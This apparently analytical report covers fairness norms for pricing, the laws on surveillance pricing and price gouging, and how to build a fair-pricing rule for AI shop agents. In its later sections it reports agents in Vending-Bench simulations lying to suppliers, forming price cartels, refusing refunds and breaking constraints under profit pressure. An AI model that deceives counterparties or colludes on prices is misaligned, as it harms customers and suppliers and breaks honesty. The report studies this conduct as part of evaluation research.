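Evidence on how people judge personalised and automated pricing is mixed. University of Colorado Boulder's *Consumers are more tolerant when algorithms drive price discrimination* (2024) describes research by Nofar Duani, Alix Barasch and Vicki Morwitz. They asked more than 350 people to imagine shopping for insurance and learning that the insurer varied its prices by age, gender and socioeconomic status. Some read that a sales manager set the prices, and others read that an algorithm did. Those told about the algorithm thought the pricing was fairer and were more willing to buy. Barasch says this is because people feel less judged by an algorithm and don't think it is trying to exploit them.

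People did not show the same leniency towards prices that vary with time and demand. In *Exploring Consumer Perceptions of Fairness in Human-Developed vs. AI-Based Pricing Algorithms* (2025), 600 English football fans rated human-designed algorithms for such pricing as fairer than AI-driven ones, which they thought were less transparent. *Who Prices the Beef?* (2025) reports that AI-driven pricing made people more willing to buy, but that they forgave a human more easily than an AI for overcharging them by mistake.

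The insurance result is a poor reason to give an agent more freedom, because the customer pays the same amount whether a person or an algorithm sets the price, and a person still decided to use the algorithm. The leniency may also not apply to agents. People in the experiment seem to have pictured an impersonal formula, but an agent is much more like the sales manager if it chats with a customer, works out that she is in a hurry and quotes her a higher price.

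### The laws and inquiries

Most US states have price-gouging statutes, but these usually apply only after officials declare an emergency. California's penal code then forbids sellers of many necessities to charge more than 10 percent above the price just before the declaration. Sellers whose costs have risen may charge more, under a formula based on the new cost and their customary markup. Florida's statute forbids a "gross disparity" between the price charged and the average price over the previous 30 days, and it also allows for higher costs. Both laws are close to dual entitlement because they use an earlier price as the reference and let sellers pass on costs. Under California's 10 percent limit, the price of a $15 shovel could rise to $16.50. But on the evening of a snow forecast nobody has declared an emergency, so a statute like this would not stop the agent from charging $20.

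Other laws require disclosure. New York's Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act, in force since November 2025 according to California Insider, requires businesses to tell customers when they use their personal data to set a price, but it doesn't restrict the price. Novak (2026) reports in *What's the Difference Between Surveillance Pricing and Dynamic Pricing?* that Washington Post subscribers learned from such a notice that the newspaper was setting prices by algorithm. A lawsuit followed in June. California's attorney general has been examining how businesses use data to individualise prices, according to Talker Research.

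The FTC proposed something similar nationwide in August 2026. *FTC proposal would require retailers to be transparent about personalized pricing* (Durbin, 2026) reports that companies would have to disclose both the practice and the types of data behind it, or risk breaking the existing law against unfair or deceptive practices. The FTC's chairman said the agency lacks the authority to ban personalised pricing in all circumstances. The policy was still a proposal in October.

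Since May 2022, the European Union's Consumer Rights Directive has required online sellers to tell consumers when they have personalised a price through automated decision-making. The European Commission has been planning a Digital Fairness Act, and its 2025 consultation on the act covered unfair personalisation and pricing practices.

Several American states and cities have gone beyond requiring disclosure. AsiaOne reports that legislators in at least 30 states considered pricing bills in 2026, and that Maryland, New Jersey and Connecticut restricted the use of shoppers' personal data to set prices. Maryland's ban applies to food retailers and took effect on 1 October. New Jersey's ban also covers groceries, and includes data that shops collect through cameras and sensors. PYMNTS's *New Jersey Bans Surveillance Pricing and Freezes Digital Shelf Labels* (2026) reports that New Jersey's ban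 is in effect, along with a one-year moratorium on new electronic shelf labels.

New York's state legislature passed a ban on surveillance pricing for certain products and services in June and sent it to the governor. On 12 November, New York City's council voted 44 to 5 for its own ban, with fines of up to $1,000 per violation, and the bill went to the mayor. Smalley (2026), in *NYC to bar surveillance pricing as momentum for bans grows nationwide*, notes that Seattle's mayor had signed a similar ban a month earlier. In Congress, a bill to ban personalised food prices has not advanced since its introduction in April, according to Congress.wiki's *Lower Grocery Prices Act* (2026).

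### The argument over discounts

Some critics think these bans would hurt the customers they are meant to protect. Paul Singer, a lawyer and former state consumer protection official whom Novak interviewed, worries that shoppers would lose the benefits of loyalty programmes. The economic argument is that a seller who can identify customers with less to spend can charge them less without cutting the price for everyone.

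Suppose lemons cost a shop $2 a bag. Ten customers would each pay up to $5 for a bag, and ten poorer ones would pay up to $3. With a single price, the shop makes $30 by charging $5 and only $20 by charging $3, so it charges $5 and the poorer customers go without. If it can tell the groups apart, it charges $5 and $3, makes $40, and sells lemons to the poorer customers too, who would lose them under a ban on personalised pricing.

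The conclusion changes if the poorer customers would pay up to $4, because the best single price is then $4 and everybody pays it. A ban would save the richer customers a dollar each without costing the poorer ones anything. So the argument holds only where a single price would be too high for poorer customers.

It also assumes that it is poorer people who would refuse to pay more, but some of them pay high prices because they have no alternative. Critics of personalised pricing describe several ways sellers could target customers by need rather than wealth. Hepner (2026), in testimony for a Senate hearing, cites a warning by Lina Khan, a former head of the FTC, that airlines may charge more to people travelling to a funeral. The FTC has described a hypothetical new parent who is shown expensive baby thermometers first in search results. These examples show what sellers could do, but not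 whether poorer customers gain or lose overall.

Supporters of the bans reply that open discounts can continue. In *CFA Joins Coalition Supporting Strong California Surveillance Pricing Bill* (2026), the Consumer Federation of America argues that California's bill, which was still pending in August, would only stop firms from secretly using personal data to charge more. New York City's ban likewise exempts loyalty programmes and discounts for students and veterans if they are legitimate and transparent.

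Other supporters think such exemptions defeat the purpose. A legal fellow quoted in EPIC's *New York City Wants to End Surveillance Pricing* (2026) calls an exemption for algorithmic discounts a possible "Trojan horse" for general price rises. A shop could raise the price of lemons to $3.99 and then give most customers a discount. The American Economic Liberties Project's *Five Corporate Loopholes Are Undermining Surveillance Pricing Bans* adds that shoppers can't tell whether a price is a real discount or the most an algorithm expects them to pay. Exempting every discount makes a ban easy to evade, but a ban with no exemptions would take away some discounts that poorer customers now get.

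Public opinion gives little support to discounts for poorer customers. In Groundwork Collaborative's poll, 72 percent of voters would accept smaller discounts if everybody were offered the same price, but many of them have little to lose. Barasch reports that people remain upset about demographic pricing even when it charges disadvantaged customers less. An agent that followed these judgments would refuse to offer a customer a discount based on her low income, even when she would otherwise go without the product.

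### Law or surveys as a source of norms

Laws are usually more precise than surveys of public opinion. An agent can check whether a price is more than 10 percent above yesterday's, but if it knows only that 82 percent of people object to a $5 rise, it can't be sure how they would judge a $2 one. But legislators use vague terms too, such as "gross disparity", and leave much to definitions and exemptions. An agent in New York City would still have to decide which discounts are "legitimate".

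Laws also have a better claim than polls to represent the public. Legislators vote openly, hear from opponents and can lose their seats, while whoever pays for a poll can choose its questions and decide whether to publish the answers. But organised interests can influence a bill more easily than they can influence a random sample of respondents. The American Economic Liberties Project blames corporate interests for the exemptions in the new bans.

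Surveys are much faster than government action. Consumer Reports completed its interviews in 11 days. The FTC published its staff report on personalised pricing in January 2025 and proposed its policy 19 months later. Maryland's governor signed the state's ban in April 2026, and it took effect almost six months after that.

The laws also leave large gaps. Owens (2026), in testimony for the same Senate hearing, called surveillance pricing "personalized price gouging", but price-gouging statutes seldom apply outside emergencies. The Maryland and New Jersey bans focus on groceries, so they would probably not stop a hardware shop's agent from charging more to customers who are unlikely to look elsewhere. A ban on using personal data would also not cover random price tests like the ones Instacart stopped, which the company insists were neither dynamic nor surveillance pricing. An agent that learns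 by trying different prices on different customers would be doing much the same thing. Pollsters can ask the public about any of these practices, but the answers have no legal force.

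## Turning the judgments into a pricing rule

An agent can check a price against dual entitlement if it has three numbers: the reference price *p*₀, the unit cost *c*₀ when that price applied, and the unit cost *c* now. The highest permitted price is then, as before,

*p*₀ + max(0, *c* − *c*₀).

The table uses invented costs, but only the change in cost affects the result.

| Case | Reference price | Cost then | Cost now | Highest permitted price |
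|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shovels, wholesale cost unchanged | $15.00 | $10.00 | $10.00 | $15.00 |
| Shovels bought after a $5 wholesale rise | $15.00 | $10.00 | $15.00 | $20.00 |
| Shovels bought after a $2 wholesale fall | $15.00 | $10.00 | $8.00 | $15.00 |
| Peanut butter bought before a 50-cent rise | $3.00 | $2.00 | $2.00 | $3.00 |
| Peanut butter bought after that rise | $3.00 | $2.00 | $2.50 | $3.50 |

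If the wholesaler had charged $5 more for each of the forty shovels, the agent could charge $20 on the night of the storm, and Kahneman and colleagues would say the shop had gained nothing.

In the peanut butter case, *c* has to be the cost of the jars already in stock, which software can easily get wrong. An agent connected to a supplier's price list sees the cost of replacing a jar, and if it uses that as *c*, it will do what most respondents called unfair.

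Shops often hold old and new stock together. Suppose the hardware shop has forty shovels that cost $10 and twenty that cost $15. If it sells the oldest first, forty customers pay $15 and the next twenty pay $20. If it averages the costs, everybody pays about $16.67. The shop takes in $1,000 either way. The peanut butter answers suggest that people judge each item's price by what the shop paid for that item, but Kahneman and colleagues didn't ask how people feel about two prices for identical shovels.

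The formula also protects profit in dollars, but many people think of a fair profit as a percentage. Eyster and colleagues cite a 1939 survey in which British businessmen described the "right" price as cost plus a markup, generally 10 percent. A shop that always adds 50 percent would respond to a cost of $15 by charging $22.50, not $20. The lettuce question didn't test a percentage markup, because the grocer in it raised his price by exactly the extra 30 cents he had paid. Without better evidence, the dollar version is the more cautious choice for an agent.

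### What the formula leaves open

According to Kahneman and colleagues, people take the most recent price as the reference unless its terms were explicitly temporary. For a new deal, they look at what competitors charge. If a shop has sold shovels at $15 for months, the reference price is $15. But if the shop lists them at $20 and has been taking $5 off, people may see a return to $20 as only the end of a discount. In the surveys, 58 percent accepted a car dealer's decision to end a $200 discount during a shortage, but only 29 percent accepted a price $200 above list.

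When prices change all day, the most recent price is a poor reference, so regulators have tried other definitions. *NY reaches price limit deal with car service Uber* (2014) reports that the company agreed to keep its emergency fares within the range of the previous 60 days, leaving out the three highest. Under rules that New York proposed in 2023, the reference for sellers that use pricing algorithms would be the median price at the same time one week before the disruption, according to National Law Review's *Proposed New York Price Gouging Rules Expand Coverage and Provide Clarity* (2023). Suppose a ride usually costs $20 but has surged to $60 on five evenings in the past two months. The Uber agreement would allow fares up to $60, while the reference price under the proposed rules would probably be $20.

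Seasonal prices pose a similar problem. Kahneman and colleagues expected hotel guests to treat the off-season rate as the reference, which makes the peak rate look unfair even if it is the same every year. California's price-gouging law avoids this by allowing hotels to make regularly scheduled seasonal price changes, as Cal OES's *Price Gouging* explains.

A new product has no earlier price and may have no competitors either. California lets the seller of such a product charge up to 50 percent more than the seller's own cost during an emergency. New York instead lets a new essential product cost at most 10 percent more than a comparable product cost before the disruption. *Understanding New York's New Price-Gouging Rules* (Ryan, 2026) summarises these rules, which the state finalised in January 2026. An agent needs only an invoice to apply California's test, but New York's requires somebody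 to decide what is comparable, which can't have been obvious for the first COVID-19 test kits.

Costs that several items share are harder still, as a 1998 dispute shows. An ice storm had cut off power in northern New York, and Chazy Hardware had one generator in stock. A court opinion published by FindLaw says that the shop bought 54 more from a supplier in Vermont to help its customers. R Street Institute's *New York's Failed Economic Case for Price-Gouging Enforcement* (2025) reports that the shop sold 40 of them in advance at its ordinary markup and put the whole cost of fetching all 54 on the other 14. The state attorney general's office thought the shop should have spread that cost over all the weekend's sales, and sued it for price gouging.

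If the trip cost $540, the shop's method adds about $39 to each of fourteen generators, and the state's method adds $10 to each of the 54. Both are ways of calculating *c*, so the formula allows either. R Street, a think tank that wants states to repeal these laws, points out that the shop would have faced no legal trouble if it had done nothing. Under dual entitlement, the shop could at least earn its usual profit on every extra generator, but only if the agent counts the truck and the driver's overtime as costs. An agent that looks only at wholesale prices would conclude that the trip loses money.

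The remaining gap comes from the suggestion by Kahneman and colleagues that sellers may charge whatever they can get for goods with an active resale market. An agent would have to decide which goods qualify, and its own prices can affect the answer. If the shop sells shovels for $15 when people would pay $20, somebody can buy ten and resell them in the car park. The shovels then have an active resale market, but only because the agent kept to the price ceiling. A person should therefore write a short list of exempt goods, such as houses and paintings, and the agent should apply the ceiling to everything else.

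### A loophole in the reference price

Dual entitlement has another problem if the latest terms always become the reference. The derivation below is original to this report and does not come from the surveys.

Suppose *p*₀ and *c*₀ are the price and cost at the most recent sale. A shop sells shovels for $15 that cost it $10. The wholesale cost rises to $15, so the shop may charge $20, and does. Then the cost falls back to $10. The shop has no duty to cut its price, so it keeps selling at $20, and its most recent sale now has a price of $20 and a cost of $10. When the cost rises to $15 again, the ceiling is $25. After *n* of these cycles, the cost is back at $10, but the price is 15 + 5*n* dollars, and the profit on each shovel has grown from $5 to 5 + 5*n* dollars.

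Dual entitlement allows every step, yet the shop ends up with a higher profit at its customers' expense and no lasting increase in costs, which the principle was supposed to prevent. A shopkeeper who reviews her prices twice a year would take a long time to gain much this way, but an agent that reprices daily could do it quickly and by accident. If the wholesale cost keeps rising 10 cents one day and falling 10 cents the next, the ceiling rises by about $18 in a year.

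One fix is to update the reference only when the price changes. The $20 price was set when the cost was $15, so a second rise to $15 would not justify a higher price. But an agent could get around this by cutting the price to $19.99 while the cost is low, which creates a new reference with a cost of $10.

It is safer to fix *p*₀ and *c*₀ on a date the agent doesn't control, and to have a person update them. With the reference price fixed at $15 and the reference cost at $10, the ceiling rises to $20 when the cost goes up and returns to $15 when the cost comes back down. The shop may still keep any saving below the original $10, but it has to reverse a price increase once the cost increase behind it has gone. This rule is stricter than the one Kahneman and colleagues described, but it fits the rug survey, in which students considered one such cycle and much preferred the store to go back to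 its old price.

The loophole matters because firms already tend to raise prices when costs rise but not to lower them when costs fall. *Professor Allan Chen studies how and why asymmetric pricing*, from the Gatton College of Business and Economics, describes Chen's research, in which dual entitlement is a key explanation for this habit.

### How large a majority forbids an action

The formula summarises many separate majority judgments, and anyone who uses it must decide how large a majority is enough. Kahneman and colleagues wrote of "a substantial majority" but gave no number.

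Small samples limit the choice of threshold. If a share *s* of *n* randomly chosen respondents object, the 95 percent margin of error is about 1.96 × √(*s*(1 − *s*)/*n*). Of 107 respondents, 82 percent objected to the higher shovel price, so the margin is 7 points and the true share is probably between 75 and 89 percent. The rule would forbid that increase whether the threshold is half or two thirds. In the factory case, 53 percent accepted keeping the table's price the same after costs fell. The margin there is 10 points, so we can't tell whether a majority of the public would accept it. Distinguishing 53 percent from an even split would take about 1,060 respondents.

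In other cases, the outcome depends on the threshold. For the scarce Red Delicious apples, 63 percent objected, with a margin of error of 9 points. That is enough to forbid the price if the threshold is half, but too imprecise to decide the case if the threshold is two thirds.

An agent also needs a default for cases without a clear verdict. Permitting the action seems more natural than forbidding it, since a rule based on public objection has little to enforce where no clear majority objects. But a firm could then keep actions permitted by commissioning small surveys. With 20 respondents the margin of error is around 21 points, so an action would be permitted even if 65 percent of them objected. Whoever sets the threshold should therefore fix the sample size too.

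Regulators have used a less formal method to turn shared opinion into a number. Regulatory Oversight's *New York AG Proposes Rules to Strengthen Price Gouging Law* (2023) quotes a justification for the state's 10 percent limit that appeals to "convergence around the illegitimacy" of larger increases. Dual entitlement has no such allowance, so a price one cent above its ceiling breaks the rule, although nobody asked survey respondents about a one-cent excess. A small tolerance would probably match public opinion better, but the original surveys don't show how large it should be.

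### A cap, a penalty or a prediction

The simplest way to use the formula is to apply the limit version of the proposal, with the ceiling as a hard cap. The owner can check the agent's conduct from the invoices and the price record. Some firms already work in roughly this way. The 31 French bakers whom Eyster and colleagues interviewed in 2007 raised their prices only when flour, utilities or wages cost more, and refused to charge more at weekends, in the tourist season or when a local competitor was away on holiday.

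An agent can stay under a cap and still charge some customers $15 and others $12 because the first group has nowhere else to go. New York's price-gouging law combines numerical thresholds with judgment. It covers disruptions caused by extreme weather, and it can apply without a declared emergency. A price rise of more than 10 percent creates a presumption of gouging, which the seller can rebut by showing that it kept the same profit margin or faced extra costs outside its control, according to the text published by the New York State Senate. For a seller with more than 30 percent of the market, any increase creates the presumption. In a 1988 decision quoted in another opinion on FindLaw, a New York court said that the use of leverage defines gouging, "not some arbitrarily drawn line of excessiveness", and a cap alone doesn't test for leverage.

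The alternative is to let the agent exceed the ceiling but subtract a penalty from its profit when it does. The price it charges then depends on the size and shape of the penalty. All forty shovels would sell at any price up to $20, so each extra dollar on the price brings in $40. If the penalty is less than $40 for each dollar above the ceiling, the agent charges $20, as it would with no rule, while a larger penalty keeps it at $15, just as a cap would. A penalty that grows with the square of the excess can lead to a price in between. If the penalty is $10 times the square, the agent maximises 40*x* − 10*x*², where *x* is the number of dollars above the ceiling, and charges $17.

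A flat penalty would fit the grocery chain question, where people objected about as much to a 5 percent difference as to a 15 percent one. But it gives the agent no reason to stop raising the price once it has exceeded the ceiling. If the flat penalty is $100, the agent accepts it and charges $20. A designer can't tell from the surveys which of these penalties is right, because respondents judged whether an action was fair, not how much profit would excuse it. One advantage of a penalty over a cap is that a small mistake in the reference price has only a small effect if the penalty starts gently.

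A third option is to replace the formula with a model that predicts what share of people would object to a described action, and to allow the agent only those actions that the model predicts fewer than half would reject. Such a model could learn from all the survey cases, including auctions, purchase limits and the tenant who took a job nearby, so it could cover conduct that the formula leaves out. But the model will make mistakes, and an agent seeking profit will tend to find them. Suppose an agent considers 100 actions, each of which 60 percent of people would reject, and the model's errors are independent with a standard deviation of 5 points. The model will predict rejection rates below 50 percent for about two of the 100 actions, and the agent can choose whichever of those earns more.

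A sensible design would probably combine a cap with a predictive model. The cap suits ordinary price increases, where the three numbers are usually available and mistakes are easy to spot. The model can screen everything else, using a safety margin below the threshold, and a person can decide the close cases. The penalty is the hardest to justify as a statement of public opinion, but it makes more sense as an estimate of lost sales.

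### How buyers who cannot see costs affect prices

Eyster and colleagues built a formal model of those lost sales. The formula uses the seller's actual cost, which the agent knows but customers usually don't. In the model, customers guess the cost from the price, work out the markup (the price divided by the cost), and enjoy the product less if the markup seems high. The quantity they buy is

*F*^(*ε* − 1) / *P*^*ε*,

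where *P* is the price, *ε* is a number above 1 that measures how sensitive demand is to price, and *F* is a fairness factor that falls as the perceived markup rises. A higher price therefore reduces sales both because it costs customers more and because they resent it.

The seller's pricing depends on how well customers judge its costs. If they can see the costs, it charges a lower markup than it would if nobody cared about fairness, and passes on cost increases in full. If they can't see the costs but infer them perfectly, fairness need not affect prices. In that case, customers infer from a 10 percent price rise that costs have risen 10 percent, so they think the markup is unchanged.

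Eyster and colleagues think that people infer too little. Their customers estimate the cost as

(old estimate)^*γ* × (usual cost share × price)^(1 − *γ*),

where *γ* lies between 0 and 1 and measures how firmly people hold on to their old estimate. Suppose customers know that a shovel used to cost the shop $10, and expect cost to make up two thirds of any price. The wholesale cost rises to $15 and the shop charges $20, as dual entitlement permits. If *γ* is 0.8, customers put the new cost at only about $10.59. They think the shop is making $9.41 on each shovel when it is still making $5.

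Customers would make the same estimate if the cost had stayed at $10 and the shop had raised its price because of the snow. They therefore can't tell an honest shop from an opportunistic one, which is consistent with the finding by Snir and colleagues that people judge an unexplained increase as harshly as one driven by demand.

A seller that wants to avoid this resentment raises its price by less than its costs would justify. Eyster and colleagues chose values for the model that match estimates from real firms. With those values, a lasting 10 percent rise in cost raises the price by 4 percent at first and 7 percent after two years. If the cost of a $15 shovel goes from $10 to $11, its price rises to $15.60 at first and $16.05 after two years. An agent that considered only resentment would start well below the dual entitlement ceiling of $16 and eventually go slightly above it, because the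 model's customers judge percentages rather than dollars.

A seller charges more when it also considers future sales. With the same values, it would charge 50 percent over cost, compared with about 6 percent if it looked only at today's sales. This is because a high price today raises customers' estimate of the cost, which makes a high price tomorrow look more reasonable. The 50 percent markup is still below the 81 percent the seller would charge if customers didn't care about fairness. In this model, an owner can't rely on a long-term view to make an agent fairer, because the agent mostly uses today's prices to get customers used to paying more.

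Some evidence supports the assumption that people infer too little. Eyster and colleagues cite a survey in which 362 people in New Jersey imagined that all prices and incomes had risen by 25 percent. Although they could afford a leather armchair as easily as before, 38 percent said they would be less likely to buy it. Eyster and colleagues found no direct evidence for another assumption, that a rising markup upsets people at least as much as an equal fall pleases them. The model also can't be used to set a price on the night of the storm, because its seller never runs out and can produce every unit at the same cost.

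Research on fair pricing can help decide whether an agent should explain its prices. In laboratory experiments that Eyster and colleagues cite, prices followed costs more closely when buyers could see the costs. An agent could show the wholesale cost of a shovel beside its price, much as the French bakers' trade union publishes a detailed breakdown of the price of bread. Bertini, Buehler and Halbheer (2017) show in a separate model that a firm whose customers underestimate its costs can increase its profit by truthfully revealing them. If customers overestimate its costs, the firm earns more when they don't find out. An agent interested only in avoiding resentment would therefore publish its invoices after a cost increase and stop when costs fell.

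## How AI agents judge and set prices, and how they could be trained on public judgments

If a language model already judged prices as the public does, and followed those judgments while running a shop, a firm could skip most of the work of writing a value specification.

### What models say is fair

The economist John Horton put the snow shovel question to GPT-3 in 2023. The 2026 revision of *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* repeats the experiment with GPT-4, which is also an old model now. In the question, a shop raises the price of its snow shovels from $15 to $16, $20, $40 or $100. The prompt assigns the model one of six political outlooks, from socialist to libertarian. Horton and his co-authors collected 100 answers for each combination of price and outlook.

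When given a left-wing outlook, GPT-4 always rated the $20 price unfair or very unfair, and it became more tolerant as the outlook moved to the right. It also rated larger rises as less fair, but the effect was small. Across several versions of the experiment, each extra dollar lowered the average rating by 0.004 to 0.009 points on a four-point scale. At that rate, a price of $100 would be rated only a third to three quarters of a point lower than a price of $16.

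GPT-4's answers varied much less than people's. In about half of the 24 combinations it gave the same answer all 100 times, whereas Canadians split 82 to 18 on the $20 price. A model can reproduce such a split if someone gives it the right mixture of outlooks, but an agent running a shop has only one outlook, and probably nobody chose it.

GPT-4 may well have been trained on text about the original survey, so the researchers checked whether it was repeating memorised answers. They translated the question into ten languages, replaced the shovels with goods such as bread before a holiday, and had GPT-4 write versions designed to draw different answers. Left-wing outlooks still produced harsher ratings, apart from some small shifts in the translated versions. These checks tested the effect of politics and don't show whether GPT-4 follows dual entitlement, for example by accepting a higher price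 for lettuce that cost the grocer more.

Models also tend to be stricter than people. *Fair Like Us?* found this when models judged ways of dividing things, and the difference is larger when models can punish. *Outraged AI* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2025) compared 4,068 simulated participants, built on four models, with 1,017 people. Each participant watched one player divide 30 points with another, and could give up some of their own 10 points to wipe out the divider's earnings. The odds of punishing were about 12 times a person's for OpenAI's o3-mini and about 45 times for DeepSeek-R1.

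People punished more often as the split became more unequal, and less often when punishing cost them more. The models mostly responded to whether the split was equal. Their rate of punishment jumped between a 15–15 split and a 16–14 split, then stayed high, and the cost affected them less than it affected people. A pricing agent that responded the same way would treat raising a shovel's price to $15.25 much like raising it to $20, although the size of a price change matters a lot to people. Current models may be less rigid, because all four models tested are old and the two that reason before answering were closer to people in how they weighed the cost.

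A test of newer models also suggests that models can make the same choices as people for different reasons. Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026), in *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, tested 12 models, including GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, on 140,000 choices between a standard and a premium product. Like people, every model chose the premium product more often when the prompt described the purchase as a treat than when it described it as routine. According to the theory under test, people do this because they care less about price and more about quality when buying a treat. Only 26 percent of the combinations of model and prompt that Sun and colleagues could analyse showed both changes. Neither larger models nor longer reasoning reliably helped.

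That experiment was about buying, not fairness. Still, a model's judgments could match the public's on shovels and lettuce for different reasons, and then differ on a case no survey has covered.

### What agents do when told to make money

The Claude model that ran Anthropic's office shop in 2025 rarely charged as much as buyers would pay. Anthropic mentions only one price increase in response to demand, from $2.50 to $2.95 for a citrus fruit, and thinks the agent should have made more of them. The agent also did not take up an offer of $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that sells online for $15. IntuitionLabs lists discounts among the reasons the shop lost money at first.

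Respondents to the shovel survey might have approved of those prices, but the agent probably wasn't following a norm of fair pricing, because it gave discounts to people who talked it into them. Low prices are weak evidence of such a norm if an agent can't refuse customers' requests. In a similar shop in the Wall Street Journal's newsroom, journalists persuaded an agent to give away its entire stock, including a PlayStation 5 and a live fish, according to PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026).

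Later models bargain much harder, at least in simulation. *Vending-Bench* (Petersson, 2025) first gave models a simulated vending machine to run, and every model failed in some runs, for example because it misread a delivery schedule or forgot an order. The current version, Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, gives a model $500 and one simulated year. The model looks for suppliers online, haggles with them by email, sets prices and answers customers who want refunds. It is told that it will be "judged solely on your bank account balance". In a variant called Vending-Bench Arena, several agents run machines at the same location. They can email and trade with each other, but each has its own score.

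In July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 played an arena game in which all three bought drinks at $1.50 a bottle. Sol proposed a minimum price of $2.15, the others agreed, and Sol immediately dropped its own price to $2.14 (Reece, 2026). Opus's water sales fell to zero overnight, according to *Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом* (Сизов, 2026). Opus accused Sol of manipulation but chose not to report it to the simulated management, reasoning that undercutting is competition, not fraud. When Opus then matched the $2.14 price, Sol complained to management and asked for a penalty. Management answered every report by saying that it might or might not act, and it never acted on any of them.

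A price ceiling based on dual entitlement might not have stopped this cartel, because rivals can agree on a minimum price below the ceiling. If water had usually sold for $2.25, a pact to charge at least $2.15 would not have broken any rule in the agents' value specification, but would still have kept customers from paying less.

Andon Labs tested three newer models in September, with six solo runs each and four arena games. The table shows their solo balances and the conduct that Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports, with two earlier models for comparison.

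| Model | Average balance after a year | Reported conduct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers, kept goods it had not paid for, sold stock it had promised to withdraw |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Proposed or joined cartels in all six arena games |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, hid duplicate shipments, refused most refunds |
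| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Lied to suppliers, refused refunds, never colluded |

Models often misremember prices, so Andon Labs counted a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in front of it or its reasoning showed that it had made the number up on purpose. In one run, Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for a can of soda. It told another supplier that it was paying $1.00, a price its current supplier had refused. The new supplier matched the false quote, which saved 35 cents a can.

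The pricing surveys offer little guidance on lying to suppliers, because they deal mostly with how firms treat customers, tenants and workers, and seldom with outright dishonesty. An agent needs a separate rule against such lies, and that rule can be justified without a survey.

The model that earned the most never lied, so misconduct and profit don't always go together. However, Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* reports that Anthropic's Opus 4.8 behaved better than its predecessors and earned less. It also used about five times as many reasoning tokens as Opus 4.7 and had to compress its memory more than twice as often, which could explain the lower earnings even if its better behavior didn't reduce them.

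Conduct also changes between releases. Opus 4.6 fixed prices with its rivals in early 2026, and Futurism reported that bottled water reached $3. Opus 4.8 fixed prices less often and no longer lied about refunds. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Fable 5 then formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of other business simulations. Opus 5 colluded in every arena game, while Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it every time. A firm that checks one model's behavior therefore learns little about the next model, even from the same developer.

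These simulations probably encourage worse conduct than an ordinary shop would. A web summary of Anthropic's safety tests, entitled *Andon Labs*, says that the arena instructions for one model threatened underperforming agents with shutdown. Andon Labs lists the day of the week, season, weather and price among the things that affect sales, but doesn't mention customers' resentment at how an agent has treated them. If resentment doesn't affect sales, an agent that keeps its prices down on a hot day gives up money and gains nothing. The weather makes the simulation a good place to repeat the shovel question, because an evaluator could check whether agents charge more for cold drinks when demand rises but their costs don't.

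The newest models have dealt with few real customers. In December 2026 Andon Labs published a test in which Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five businesses with $1,000 apiece and ran them for 77 hours. Faisal (2026), in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*, reports that all fifteen lost money and that Astra came first without selling anything. The sales on Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* total twelve, far too few to show how these models treat customers.

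### Whether a model's judgments predict its conduct

Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic launches Claude Opus 5, its fourth model in two months* that Anthropic launched Opus 5 in July 2026 as its most aligned model. According to TechFeed, Anthropic had found that Opus 5 had the lowest rate of deceptive behaviour among its recent models, and news of the cartels came out five days later. A model that seldom deceives people in one set of tests can still fix prices in another. The low rate of deception was a poor guide to how Opus 5 would treat its rivals' customers.

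*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) compares 12 models more systematically, using 40 scenarios in which an agent has to reach a performance target over many steps and breaking an ethical, legal or safety constraint would help it get there. Each scenario has two versions, one that instructs the agent to get the result by improper means and one that only provides the incentive. The share of runs with violations ranged from 1.3 to 71.4 percent across the models, and was between 30 and 50 percent for nine of them.

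Li and colleagues then had the models assess the same conduct separately, without the target. The models often recognised that what they had done as agents was unethical, so ignorance doesn't fully explain the violations. Teaching a model what the public thinks of a price may therefore not be enough to stop it charging that price.

Agents may behave worse when the business they run is losing money. *Claude Coke*, a position paper by Hollbeck, Peters and colleagues (2026), describes simulated economies of small businesses run by agents, many of which went bankrupt. Financial pressure changed which tools the agents chose, and the choices that offered a way out of debt were often harmful. An agent that holds a shop's prices steady through a profitable winter could therefore still raise them unfairly when the shop is losing money.

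Instructions about what to care about also strongly affect models' choices. In another experiment in *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents*, models divided money between two players. Models told to care only about fairness nearly always chose the more equal division, while those told to care only about their own payoff took the larger share. An owner who writes "maximise profit" is giving the second kind of instruction, and it may outweigh the answers the model would give in a survey.

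All of this evidence is indirect. A proper test, which none of the experiments described here included, would ask a model to rate the shovel, lettuce and peanut butter cases, then have the same model run a simulated shop where those cases come up, with real invoices and a profit target. The gap between its ratings and its prices would show how much it still follows the public's judgment when told to make money.

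### Writing principles from public input

One way to teach a model public judgments is to write them as principles and train the model to follow them. Anthropic calls its version of this method constitutional AI. The model criticises and rewrites its own answers using a list of principles. It then compares pairs of answers, picks the one in each pair that fits the principles better, and learns from those choices.

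Developers usually write the list of principles themselves. For *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) instead had about 1,000 Americans propose statements about how a chatbot should behave and vote on each other's proposals. The researchers kept the statements with broad support across groups with different opinions and turned them into principles. They then trained one model on the public's list and another on Anthropic's.

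The two lists overlapped by roughly half. The model trained on the public's list showed less bias across nine social dimensions, such as age and disability, and did about as well as the other model at language and mathematics. People found the two models equally helpful. This shows that public input can change a model without making it less useful, although the change was modest and did not concern prices.

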